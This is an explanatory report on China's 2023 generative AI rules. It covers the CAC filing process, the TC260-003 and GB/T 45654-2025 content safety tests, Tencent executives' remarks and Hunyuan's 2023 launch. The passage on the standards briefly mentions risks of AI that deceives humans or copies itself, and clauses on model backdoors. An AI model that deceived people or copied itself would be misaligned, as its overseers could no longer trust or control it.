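# Pony Ma, Tencent and China's 2023 rules on generative AI

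## What China's 2023 rules required of AI companies

Pony Ma (Ma Huateng) is a co-founder of Tencent and its chairman and chief executive. Tencent, based in Shenzhen, runs the messaging app WeChat, which has more than a billion users. Since September 2023 it has also offered the public its own AI models, under the name Hunyuan. Chinese law puts extra duties on online services that can sway public opinion, and WeChat has many of the functions that bring a service under these rules. China introduced the first of these duties in 2018, and Reuters, in *China* (2018), named Tencent among the companies subject to them.

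In July 2023 China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services extended those duties to generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting. Six other bodies joined it: the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries for education, science, industry and public security. The heads of all seven signed the order issuing the measures, which was dated 10 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August (CAC, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023).

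### What the Interim Measures contain

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated in AGORA, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface that other companies build on. They do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Tencent could therefore train a model and use it internally without being subject to these rules until it opened the model to the public.

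The Interim Measures treat a provider as the producer of the content its model generates, which makes it responsible for that content much as a publisher would be. A provider that finds illegal output must stop generating it, take it down, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. If a user breaks the law, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the violation.

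Training data must come from lawful sources and must not infringe anyone's intellectual property, and using personal information requires the person's consent or another legal basis. Providers must also take "effective measures" to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data. Inspectors may ask them to explain where the data came from and how human workers tagged it. For labelling, the Interim Measures mostly rely on the rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media), in force since January 2023, which set out how providers must mark generated images, video and similar content.

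Article 4 contains the clause that foreign coverage quotes most, which requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list of twelve, including prosperity, harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. The same clause lists forbidden content: incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". In practice, the clause restricts companies almost entirely through this list of forbidden content, as later technical standards made clear.

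### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC's first version, published on 11 April 2023, was much harsher. It is available in English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Scope includes research and development | Exempt unless the public gets the service |
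| Accuracy of outputs | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Provider takes effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its truth and accuracy | Provider takes effective measures to increase them |
| Forbidden outputs | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Correction and a report to the authorities, no fixed deadline |
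| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that other laws do not cover | None of its own; warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |
| Support for innovation | One article backing home-grown technology | Equal weight for development and security; articles on shared computing power and public training data |

The change on accuracy mattered most. No developer can guarantee that everything a language model produces is true, so the April wording would have put every chatbot in China in breach from launch. Removing the fine mattered much less. The maximum was about $14,000, a trivial sum for a company of Tencent's size, and other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, still carry penalties. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) interpreted the removal of the fine and of the power to terminate a service as a preference for first guiding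 companies into compliance.

段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, wrote in *平衡与发展* that the exemption greatly reduced the compliance burden while a model is still in development, and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI only for their own internal work.

### Algorithm filing and the security assessment

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires public AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. Both procedures come from older rules, and the article does not describe them.

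Algorithm filing began in March 2022 under a regulation aimed at recommendation systems, the software that picks the next video or news item. On paper, providers register after launch. According to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a provider has ten working days after launch to enter its details in an online system: its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. If the documents are complete, the national or provincial cyberspace office has 30 working days to grant the filing and issue a number, which the provider must show on its site or app. The regulation sets a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for providers that fail to file and refuse to correct the failure, the same range that was dropped from the Interim Measures.

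The security assessment is older still. DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) gives the regulation that created it, in force since 30 November 2018. It covers forums, chat groups, public accounts, short video, streaming and mini-apps, and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or could move people to act together. The company assesses itself or hires someone to do it. It has to check, among other things:

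- whether it has enough security staff and content reviewers;
- how it verifies users' real identities and keeps logs of what they do;
- how it stops illegal information from spreading;
- whether it can give technical help to the regulator, the police and the state security organs.

Before launching a new service or technology, a company must submit the report to the local cyberspace office and the local police through a national online platform. They review the written report, can order the company to repeat the work, and can inspect its premises.

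The process that developed around generative AI is more demanding than these two procedures suggest. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous analyst, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through it for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The lawyers described two parallel systems. The original algorithm filing was easy and largely a formality. Public-facing products also required a separate filing of the generative AI service, which the text of the Interim Measures does not mention.

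For that second filing, a company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its data annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial cyberspace office accounts on the unreleased model, so that officials or their contractors can question it directly. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. One lawyer remarked that no company can really fail, though it can repeat this process for a long time. The police, who enforce the 2018 assessment with the CAC, do not enforce this one.

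Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether companies apply or wait for the CAC to ask, and on whether provincial offices run tests or only forward the documents. Accounts also differ on how the two filings fit together. In 2024 companies typically did the algorithm filing first and the larger generative AI filing afterwards. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Fangda Partners, instead divides the filings by component. In a product with a generative model, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm, the model needs the generative AI filing with the provincial office, and the other two need algorithm filing with the central CAC. The practice may have changed between 2024 and 2026.

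### How a test measures core socialist values

An official with a test account can judge answers by eye, but a developer preparing for that test needs firmer criteria. In February 2024, TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, provided them in TC260-003, which sets out what a company must check before it files. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document's listed drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Ant Group, but not Tencent.

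TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is labeled as content that violates the core socialist values. Its eight items are subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits. Of the remaining risks, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, seven concern other people's rights, and two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine.

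That is Article 4's list of forbidden content, almost item for item. To pass as upholding the core socialist values, a model has to avoid eight kinds of output. It is not tested on whether it promotes harmony or patriotism. Chinese regulators call this kind of work content safety.

The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other risks. The developer then asks the model at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The developer has to meet that threshold on three samples. People judge one sample, a keyword filter checks another, and a classification model (software trained to sort text into categories) checks the third.

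In a sample of 1,000 questions, a model can give up to 100 bad answers and still pass. This limit applies to the total, not to each group of questions. If the smallest permitted bank has the minimum 50 questions for each of the eight core-values items, those 400 questions make up a fifth of the bank, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. A model could get 100 of these wrong and still pass if it gave no bad answers to the rest.

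A second test closes much of that gap. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, all from the core-values and discrimination groups, and tests the model on a sample of at least 300. The model must refuse 95 percent of them, which means it may answer no more than 15 in 300. Another bank of 500 contains questions that the model should not refuse, and it may refuse no more than 15 in 300 of those. These questions must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", along with topics such as gender and health, so a developer cannot pass by having the model refuse every question about China.

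Companies may not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Reviewers then check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96 percent of them must be clean. They also run software over at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

The successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). It keeps the 31 risks, the bank sizes and the pass marks, but merges the two software checks of outputs into one. The question banks must now cover every language and every medium the service offers. New clauses deal with backdoors in models and with models that run on a phone or other device. The new standard omits a passage in TC260-003 that told providers to watch for long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans, copy itself,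 or help to make biological or chemical weapons. TC260-003 set no test for these risks. The list of drafters again omits Tencent but now includes DeepSeek.

GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard that companies are not legally required to follow, and developers grade themselves. Bit Wise pointed out in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, which was based on the 2024 draft, that the tests use plain questions and do not require anyone to try to trick the model. But the authorities run their own checks afterwards, and the published pass marks seem to be minimums. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, because provincial offices often ask for more than the standard requires.

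### Help or hindrance

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, has made the best-known case that these rules favour the industry. Zhang (2023), in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, argued that the government was using the Interim Measures to build up the sector, despite the popular view of Chinese control. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, developed this into a theory that law in China often works as a signal of what the leadership wants, which companies, local governments and investors use to coordinate. She thinks the Interim Measures give the public little protection and signalled to the industry that the state supported it.

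Zhang attributes the leniency to the state's incentives. The Chinese state makes AI policy, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict rules would hurt its own interests. The economy was also weak in 2023, and American limits on chip exports had made AI a matter of national rivalry. She warns that lenient rules may leave regulators lagging behind when accidents happen. In her op-ed, Zhang (2023) added that shielding large technology firms from accountability could entrench them and stifle later innovation. She doesn't expect the leniency to last. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* describes her three-phase pattern, in which a relaxed period is followed by a sudden crackdown and then another relaxed period, and gives the antitrust penalties on Alibaba and Tencent as the example.

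Zhang herself cites critics of the rules, including Helen Toner and colleagues, who feared that the many duties on content, data, intellectual property and ethics would hold Chinese developers back. Developers have shown signs of strain. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly argued for loosening controls on training data and placing more of the restrictions on outputs, and Bit Wise reports that developers already struggle to find enough clean, high-quality text. Zhang also notes that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, which restricted both companies but kept a foreign competitor away from their users.

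Much of the disagreement is over whether the filing is a registration or a licence. Zhang wrote that many companies now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' descriptions of test accounts and repeated rounds of adjustment support Sheehan. Zhang's reading fits the text of the Interim Measures better than it fits how the filing works in practice.

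Still, the CAC had accepted 190 filings by August 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025 (Xinhua, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025). It publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many applicants gave up. The state seems to be strict about political content and relaxed about most of the rest. Lawyers told Bit Wise, for instance, that the rules on copyright and the tracing of data are hard to enforce. If so, the rules are probably less of a burden for Tencent than for a start-up, because Tencent has moderated WeChat for years and already employs people who do this work.

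### What has changed since 2023

The largest addition is a set of CAC labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a technical standard, GB 45438-2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026) classes this standard as mandatory, unlike the content safety standard. AI-generated material now needs explicit labels, which a reader or viewer can notice, and implicit ones, stored in the file's metadata. Two further standards, on pre-training data and data annotation, followed that November. TC260 also issued a standard on emergency response in September, covering AI-made misinformation and cyberattacks among other things, according to Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025).

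An app that runs directly on a model that has already completed the full filing now usually needs only a simpler registration, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026). This makes a filed model more useful to a company like Tencent, because other businesses can build on it without repeating the whole process.

Enforcement has tightened in other areas. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, particularly popular ones or those that generate illegal content. AI companions that imitate a human being must now undergo a security assessment once they pass certain thresholds, such as a million registered users, and app stores must verify compliance before listing a service. The founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content that its AI generated.

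The Interim Measures appear still to apply in late 2026, more than three years after they took effect. Yin and colleagues treat them as current law, and Sabio's guide, updated in August 2026, describes a filing system in full operation. The obvious replacement would be a general AI law, which is on the national legislature's agenda, but no draft was public as of May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

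## What Pony Ma and Martin Lau said about AI and regulation

Pony Ma has mostly talked about how fast Tencent should build AI and whom the technology should benefit. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said plainly that AI needs regulating. Lau answers many of the questions about AI on the company's calls with financial analysts. Ma is often described as balancing innovation against regulation, but that description combines his statements with Lau's.

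### "Tech for good" and the crackdown

Ma's public theme before 2023 was "tech for good", a slogan Tencent adopted in 2019. He attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in 2018 and addressed it by audio link in 2021. According to South China Morning Post's *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes ‘tech for good’ at Shanghai AI conference*, he described a project with the National Astronomical Observatory to search for new stars, repeated the slogan, and avoided mentioning the government's campaign against large technology companies.

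That campaign had begun in late 2020. In October Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who is not related to Pony Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. They then imposed antitrust penalties on Alibaba and Tencent. By 2021 the newspaper treated even Pony Ma's audio speech as a possible signal that he was in favour with Beijing.

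In May 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that Ma had made no major public appearance since early 2021, when he attended the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, as a delegate. He submitted proposals to the 2022 session, but no photograph or video showed him there.

In his preface to Tencent's *腾讯可持续社会价值报告（2021）*, the company's first report on its social programmes, he acknowledged that revenue and profit were growing more slowly. He wrote that this was a chance for Tencent to improve by concentrating on users, technology and social responsibility. In an environmental, social and governance report that April, Tencent (2022) said it was ready for the industry's "new normal" and listed compliance among the long-standing concerns of its corporate culture.

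Ma continued this theme after ChatGPT appeared. In *Pony Ma*, an article that Tencent published in English on 2 March, Ma (2023) described an emergency system that calls nearby volunteers when someone collapses, AI that lets people with hearing loss reach an ambulance by text, and AI that helps a radio telescope find pulsars. The published extract does not discuss the risks of AI or how to regulate it. The CAC released its draft rules less than six weeks later.

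### The light bulb

Ma's best-known remarks on AI date from Tencent's shareholder meeting in May 2023. Deng and Jiang date the meeting to Wednesday 17 May in *China's Big Tech bosses take different business approaches towards generative AI*, while Li (2023) dates it to 18 May in *Pony Ma*, an article for the news site TMTPost. Both articles take Ma's words from The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, and translate them slightly differently.

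Asked about AI and ChatGPT, Ma said that Tencent had first thought of AI as the opportunity of a decade, but that it now looked far rarer, comparable to the arrival of electricity in the industrial revolution. He argued that this was a reason for patience, because over a long period it matters little who invents the light bulb a month earlier. He thought it more important to build a solid base of algorithms, computing power and data, and above all to find uses for the technology. He said Tencent was working hard on AI but would not hurry to show unfinished products. Many companies, he said, were "too hasty" and seemed to be trying to lift their share prices.

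Baidu had demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March, and Deng and Jiang contrasted Ma's approach with the speed of Baidu and Alibaba. Ma's reasons for going slowly concerned engineering and markets. He argued that a company gains little by launching early with a weak product. He did not cite worries about harm, and he did not mention the government or the draft rules in either version of his remarks. Lau had taken the same position in March, when he told an audience that Tencent would try to do AI "right rather than do it in a rush".

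### Lau's answer to the analysts

Tencent's results call for the first quarter of 2023 was also on 17 May. Ma opened it with prepared remarks, in which he called AI a "growth multiplier", and then handed over to his colleagues. Ronald Keung of Goldman Sachs asked about regulation, along with the future market for AI models and the supply of chips.

Lau's reply on regulation was only a few sentences long. He indicated that Tencent had to expect regulation of the industry, and that this was not peculiar to China (Tencent, 2023). He pointed to the extensive public discussion in the United States, where the founder of OpenAI had been testifying and asking for rules, a reference to Sam Altman's appearance before the Senate that week. He called regulation necessary, and added that under the right framework "the government stance is supportive of innovation" and the industry would have room for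 healthy growth. An automatic transcript lists some of these lines under James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, but Li, who reported on the call at the time, attributed the answer to Lau.

The CAC's draft was then five weeks old, and Lau did not discuss any of its clauses, though one applied directly to something he said later in the call. An analyst asked whether the training data for Hunyuan, Tencent's own model, included the open internet. According to Li, Lau replied that the company basically collected data from across the entire internet and added high-quality public data from China. The April draft would have required Tencent to ensure that all of this data was true and accurate. No company could do that for data scraped from the web, so Lau presumably had an opinion on the clause.

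His general prediction held up well. In July the CAC softened that requirement and several others.

### "Huge pain"

Ma's most worried statement came that summer, in a preface to Tencent's second social value report. Dao Insights' *Tencent chief warns of “huge pain” ahead as AI advances* gives the main passages in English. Ma wrote that the new wave of technology represented by AI might raise human well-being to a new level "but could also inflict huge pain" during radical change. He argued that science and technology therefore had to centre on people, and that their use had to rest on "broad consensus, collaboration, and action".

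Ma attributed the pain to the process of change itself. He seems to have meant lost jobs and social upheaval more than the content that the Interim Measures forbid, though the translated passages do not make this certain. They also do not specify who should act. A call for broad consensus might include legislation, or it might mean companies and the public reaching agreement themselves.

Dao Insights connected the preface to the new rules, writing that the harms the CAC wanted to prevent paralleled Ma's concerns, but Ma's quoted words do not refer to any rule. The preface was still unusual, because other Chinese technology leaders had been quiet about the dangers of AI, according to the same article. Ma had no evident need to raise the subject in a report about Tencent's good works, so the warning is probably better evidence of his own thinking than a sentence in favour of regulation would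 have been.

### The day after the rules took effect

Tencent held its next results call on 16 August 2023, one day after the Interim Measures came into force, and nobody on the call mentioned them (Tencent, 2023).

Ma spent one sentence of his opening remarks on generative AI, saying that Tencent was testing its own model internally and helping cloud customers use open-source ones. Keung then asked about plans for a consumer chatbot. Lau answered that Tencent's model was among the best produced in China, according to the company's own tests, and that Tencent was preparing to launch it later in the year. He didn't mention the security assessment and filing that a public launch now required. None of the eight analysts who asked questions raised the new AI rules. The business review in Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2023), published the same day, also covers generative AI without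 mentioning the rules.

Regulation did come up. William Packer, one of the eight, wanted to know about recent developments in games, short video and financial technology, and about a separate CAC proposal to protect children online. Lau said that regulation had been moving towards "normalization" and that the official stance had now become somewhat more supportive as well. He had several examples:

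- the country's top leaders had repeatedly affirmed the role of private companies and internet platforms;
- financial regulators had announced in early July that their disciplinary action against the sector was over;
- the state planning commission had praised internet platforms for investing in start-ups and had named two of Tencent's investments;
- the authorities were approving new games at a normal rate.

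He was more specific about the children's rules than he had been about AI in May. He said Tencent would "fully support and embrace the policy" and was already doing much of what it would require. The CAC had proposed daily limits of 40 to 120 minutes, and the teenage mode on Tencent's short-video service already had a 40-minute limit. Tencent's restrictions on games were stricter than the proposal. He expected no material effect on the business because children brought in very little revenue.

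Lau could have given much the same answer about the Interim Measures, but nobody asked. The most likely reason is that Tencent had no public chatbot in August 2023, so the rules could not yet cost it any sales, and analysts were concerned with advertising and games. There is little reason to read the silence as protest or approval.

### What public support for regulation can show

After what happened to Ant Group, a Chinese executive had good reason to call a new rule necessary whether or not he liked it. Lau's endorsement in May 2023 therefore reveals little about what he thought of AI regulation, and the word "supportive" reveals even less. In July 2023 China's central bank fined Tenpay, Tencent's payments arm, about 2.99 billion yuan. That is almost 30,000 times the largest fine in the CAC's April draft and about 11 percent of the second-quarter profit attributable to Tencent's shareholders.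 In its August results, Tencent reported the fine and also said it looked forward to new financial services "under the supportive regulatory framework".

Political pressure is only part of the explanation. Altman asked for AI regulation in the same week as Lau, in a country where he could safely have opposed it. Large technology companies often have business reasons to accept rules, and Tencent had more than most because of its long experience moderating WeChat. Chinese companies could also object to particular requirements, as Alibaba did over training data in April 2024.

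Alibaba's objection named a requirement and proposed an alternative. Lau's remarks on AI did neither, so they were less informative. He was speaking to investors, who mainly wanted to know whether the government would be an obstacle, and he told them it would not.

### Ma in 2024 and 2025

In January 2024 Ma spoke at Tencent's annual meeting in Shenzhen. The Chinese outlet Jiemian published parts of the speech, and a person with direct knowledge confirmed them to Reuters, whose story BusinessLIVE carried. Ma bluntly criticized the company's recent games for much of the speech, but he was more satisfied with its progress on AI: "We can finally follow the pace of the first-tier companies." He said Tencent was not the leader but was at least not too far behind. He wanted staff to build Hunyuan into existing businesses to make them more efficient, and he did not expect a huge application based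 purely on AI within the next year or two.

If Tencent had only just caught up by January 2024, as "finally" suggests, it was behind in May 2023, when Ma used the light bulb comparison to tell shareholders that a month's lead did not matter. He may well have believed this, since he kept saying similar things after Tencent had caught up, but it was also a convenient belief for the head of a company that was behind. The published parts of the January speech do not mention regulation.

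No direct comment by Ma on the Interim Measures has been found in his speeches, calls and prefaces from this period. He may have commented elsewhere, perhaps to officials or inside the company. The public evidence only partly supports the description of him as someone who balances innovation and regulation. He was enthusiastic about AI but also warned about haste and social disruption. He did not propose regulation as the remedy for either.

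Ma's next preface, published in mid-2024 in Tencent's *腾讯可持续社会价值报告2023*, did not repeat his warning of pain. He wrote that AI was having a deep and revolutionary effect on human society, and mentioned a national prize that Hunyuan had won. He did not discuss rules for AI, but he wrote that Tencent's social programmes strongly echoed what the state was advocating, and tied them to "new quality productive forces", the leadership's phrase for growth driven by advanced technology.

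By mid-2025 Ma was writing about AI at much greater length, and the preface to Tencent's *腾讯可持续社会价值报告2024* is almost entirely about it. He compared AI with electricity again, and added the example of TCP/IP, the internet's underlying protocol. Engineers had it in the 1970s, but it was not widely used until the World Wide Web arrived more than a decade later. He drew the same lesson from it as from the light bulb, that a technology creates value when people find uses for it. But he was no longer patient. Tencent was updating Hunyuan and its chatbot, Yuanbao, almost weekly or even daily, and Ma wrote that he spent every day immersed in the subject. Many Tencent products also ran on models from its Chinese competitor DeepSeek, so that users could choose whichever suited them best.

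Ma again expressed some of the worry from 2023, but more mildly. He expected AI to affect society in unprecedented ways and acknowledged many people were anxious about living with it. He said three things could send its development off course: short-term hype, technical showing off that does nothing for users, and applications that might make inequality worse. To avoid them, he said, companies had to correct their direction in time and hold to an ethics of technology.

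He also wrote about governance more directly than in his earlier prefaces, saying that AI needed "governance and self-restraint" to keep it knowable, usable, controllable and trustworthy. He did not say what part the government should play. Near the end, he wrote that using AI for good is not an external requirement and that the drive to do it comes from within the company. The Interim Measures had by then been legally binding for almost two years.

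## How Hunyuan reached the public in 2023

Within a few months in 2023, Tencent took Hunyuan from internal use to business customers and then to the general public, and the company's legal duties grew as it did so. Only six weeks after saying it was testing the model internally, Tencent announced that the public would get access.

### From internal tests to a public launch

Tencent disclosed its internal tests of Hunyuan on 3 August. It had built the model in-house, and its cloud, games, advertising, search and financial technology businesses were among those testing it, according to Maginative's *China Begins Testing "Hunyuan" AI Model Internally*, which relays a Reuters report. Tencent had first connected the model to advertising, online meetings and documents in May, according to a later presentation by 王伟 of Tencent Cloud. Tencent's programmers also used Hunyuan to write code, and customer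 service staff used it to answer questions, as Cao (2023) reported in *Tencent unveils Hunyuan foundation AI model for enterprises*. The Interim Measures required nothing of Tencent for such internal use, even after they took effect on 15 August.

On 7 September, at its annual summit in Shenzhen, Tencent opened Hunyuan to companies in China. They could connect to it through a programming interface on Tencent Cloud, adapt it to their needs, and test and build apps with it. Tencent said the model had over 100 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on over 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Tencent had also connected Hunyuan to 50 of its own products ("more than 50", according to Cheng (2023), in *Tencent unveils large language model*). For instance, Tencent Meeting used it to write minutes, and Tencent Docs used it to draft text. Whether Tencent needed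 the CAC's approval to open Hunyuan to companies depends on whether business customers count as the public.

The last step, the public launch, clearly did need approval. On Friday 15 September Tencent announced that it would launch Hunyuan to the public "after receiving regulatory approval", according to Reuters' *Tencent to launch AI model to public after regulatory approval* (2023). A public chatbot falls under Article 17, so Tencent had to complete the security assessment and the filing. It had no published pass marks to aim for, because the TC260-003 test standard did not come out until the following February. The Reuters story is one sentence long and does not give the date of the CAC's approval.

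### Baidu and the first approvals

Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone at about 11 p.m. on 30 August, ending a period of test access and waiting lists. KrASIA reported that the authorities had approved eight organisations that night, five from Beijing and three from Shanghai. China Daily (2023) listed them as Baidu, ByteDance, Baichuan, SenseTime, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and two research institutes, and dated the opening to 31 August. Yicai Global reported that Alibaba and iFlytek had also applied for approval. Tencent's announcement came about two weeks after Baidu's launch.

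Tencent's approval may have come before its announcement. Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* put the first batch at 11 models rather than eight, and DIGITIMES's *China greenlights first batch of 11 LLMs* named Tencent and Huawei among the companies approved on 31 August. The two counts are compatible if eight of the 11 models came from Beijing and Shanghai and three from elsewhere. Tencent and Huawei are both based in Shenzhen.

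Some evidence points against an approval at the end of August. Tencent's announcement of 7 September does not mention one, though it would have been natural to advertise it to customers. Cao described the public chatbot as still on hold that day, and Cheng still counted eight approved firms on 8 September. Even so, the end of August looks slightly more likely than mid-September, because it accounts for the other three models, but the evidence is thin.

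### Tencent's entries in the CAC's lists

Nobody could check at the time whether Hunyuan was on a national list of approved generative AI services, because the CAC released the first one on 2 April 2024, more than six months after the launch. According to DataGuidance, the list gives each model's name, the entity that filed it, its territory and its registration number.

In June 2023 the CAC published 41 entries for AI-generated content in the older list of filed algorithms, covering large models, image and video generators, voice synthesis and customer service. TechNode (2023) reported that companies affiliated with Tencent were among those listed, but it did not specify which algorithms they had filed, so this is not evidence that Hunyuan was one of them.

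Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined both lists and found 52 records linked to Tencent by April 2025. Only Alibaba and its affiliate Ant had more, with 66. DeepSeek had three, so the count is a poor measure of model quality. Large companies accumulate records because each subsidiary and app may need its own. The same model can also appear twice. According to Bit Wise, Baidu has one filing for the consumer version of Ernie and another, as "technology support", for the products it sells to businesses.

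The two lists number their entries differently. PengCheng Mind, a model from a state laboratory in Tencent's home province of Guangdong, has one number of each type:

- Guangdong-pengchengmind-20240124, in the list of generative AI services;
- 440305532159901240017, in the list of algorithms.

The first number appears to end in a date, so Hunyuan's equivalent would probably show whether the CAC approved it in August or September 2023. Neither Tencent's announcement nor the Reuters story gave a number. Trivium China's written report gives only a total for Tencent, but its downloadable spreadsheet contains the individual records.

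Across the two lists, an entry can also include the approval date, a very brief description of the tool, whether it serves businesses or consumers, and, for consumer tools, the app or website it appears in. Entries have no field for test results, training data, blocked keywords or the changes officials demanded before accepting the model. An entry therefore shows that Tencent got a model through the process, but not how well the model did or how many attempts it took.

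### Did business customers need to wait?

Tencent gave business customers access eight days before it announced the approval. If DIGITIMES was right that the approval came on 31 August, it preceded that access and there is no legal question. If the approval came after 7 September, whether the access was legal depends on two provisions that support opposite answers. One exempts AI that a company does not offer to the public, and the other counts supply through a programming interface as providing a service.

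Tencent could argue that its customers were companies with cloud accounts and that no member of the public could use Hunyuan through this arrangement. That fits the exemption, but if sales to businesses were always exempt, the wording on programming interfaces would cover almost nothing, since most customers for such an interface are businesses. A strict regulator could answer that supplying the interface made Tencent a provider from the first day. That reading is too broad, because a model that a bank uses only to summarise its own files would then count as a public service.

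The most natural reading that gives both provisions some effect depends on who ultimately uses the model. On that reading, Tencent would become a provider to the public once a customer opened an app built on Hunyuan to ordinary users. Tencent offered access for "testing and building apps", and a customer could easily spend eight days on that without releasing anything. Article 17 also covers only services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, so it presumably excludes a tool for drafting invoices.

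Officials may have applied the rules more strictly than this. People in the industry told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly and may include some products meant only for business users. The separate deep synthesis rules also apply to companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. 解 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the supplier must file its algorithm too if that service can influence opinion. But the ordinary algorithm filing was due within ten working days of 7 September, or by 21 September, so a filing completed by the 15th would have been on time, although the security assessment has no such grace period.

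Even specialists such as 解 and 赵 (2023), also of Han Kun, described their analysis of the two procedures as based on limited practical experience when they published *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* ten days before Tencent's summit.

Tencent's own products are harder to judge than the programming interface. The 50 it had connected to Hunyuan included WeChat's search function and the QQ Browser, which ordinary people use. If Hunyuan was already writing answers for them on 7 September, Tencent was offering it to the public under any reading of the rules. But "connected" could equally mean a trial with staff or a function users could not see, and Tencent did not say which. There is no sign that the CAC objected to any of this, and the evidence does not show a breach.

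### Why Tencent launched after Baidu

Tencent's executives presented their priorities as a choice. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent Cloud, said at the summit that the company had balanced the excitement of consumer chatbots against businesses' need for greater efficiency, lower costs and data protection. Jiang Jie, a vice-president, said that large Chinese technology companies should develop models gradually and be frank about the gap with foreign ones, according to Yicai Global. Both remarks are consistent with Ma's light bulb comparison, but all three could also have come from a company that was simply late. Lau had said in August that a launch was coming later in the year, which does not suggest that Tencent was holding back on principle.

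The regulator certainly affected the timing. Baidu demonstrated Ernie Bot in March but could not open it fully until the night of 30 August. Launching without permission was risky even before the Interim Measures took effect. According to 解 and 赵, a leading app store operator announced on 31 July that it was removing nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT, and told developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China. By making everyone wait, the CAC reduced Baidu's lead over Tencent from several months to about two weeks. Whether it also caused the remaining two-week gap depends on the disputed date of Tencent's approval. If Tencent already had permission on 31 August, it probably held the news back for its own reasons, such as keeping its annual summit focused on business customers.

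Tencent described Hunyuan as good but not the best. Jiang said it beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, in many respects but was still behind GPT-4, though Cheng reports him saying that it was better than GPT-4 at writing long Chinese texts and at some mathematics. Gao reports in *China’s tech giant Tencent releases a large language model Hunyuan* that Tencent also said Hunyuan made things up 30 to 50 percent less often than OpenAI's models. These are a seller's claims at a product launch, but Tencent was willing to let paying customers build on the model on 7 September, a week before the public announcement, so it almost certainly considered it usable by then. A public chatbot attracts more people who try to make it say something forbidden, and Tencent may have wanted extra time to prepare for that.

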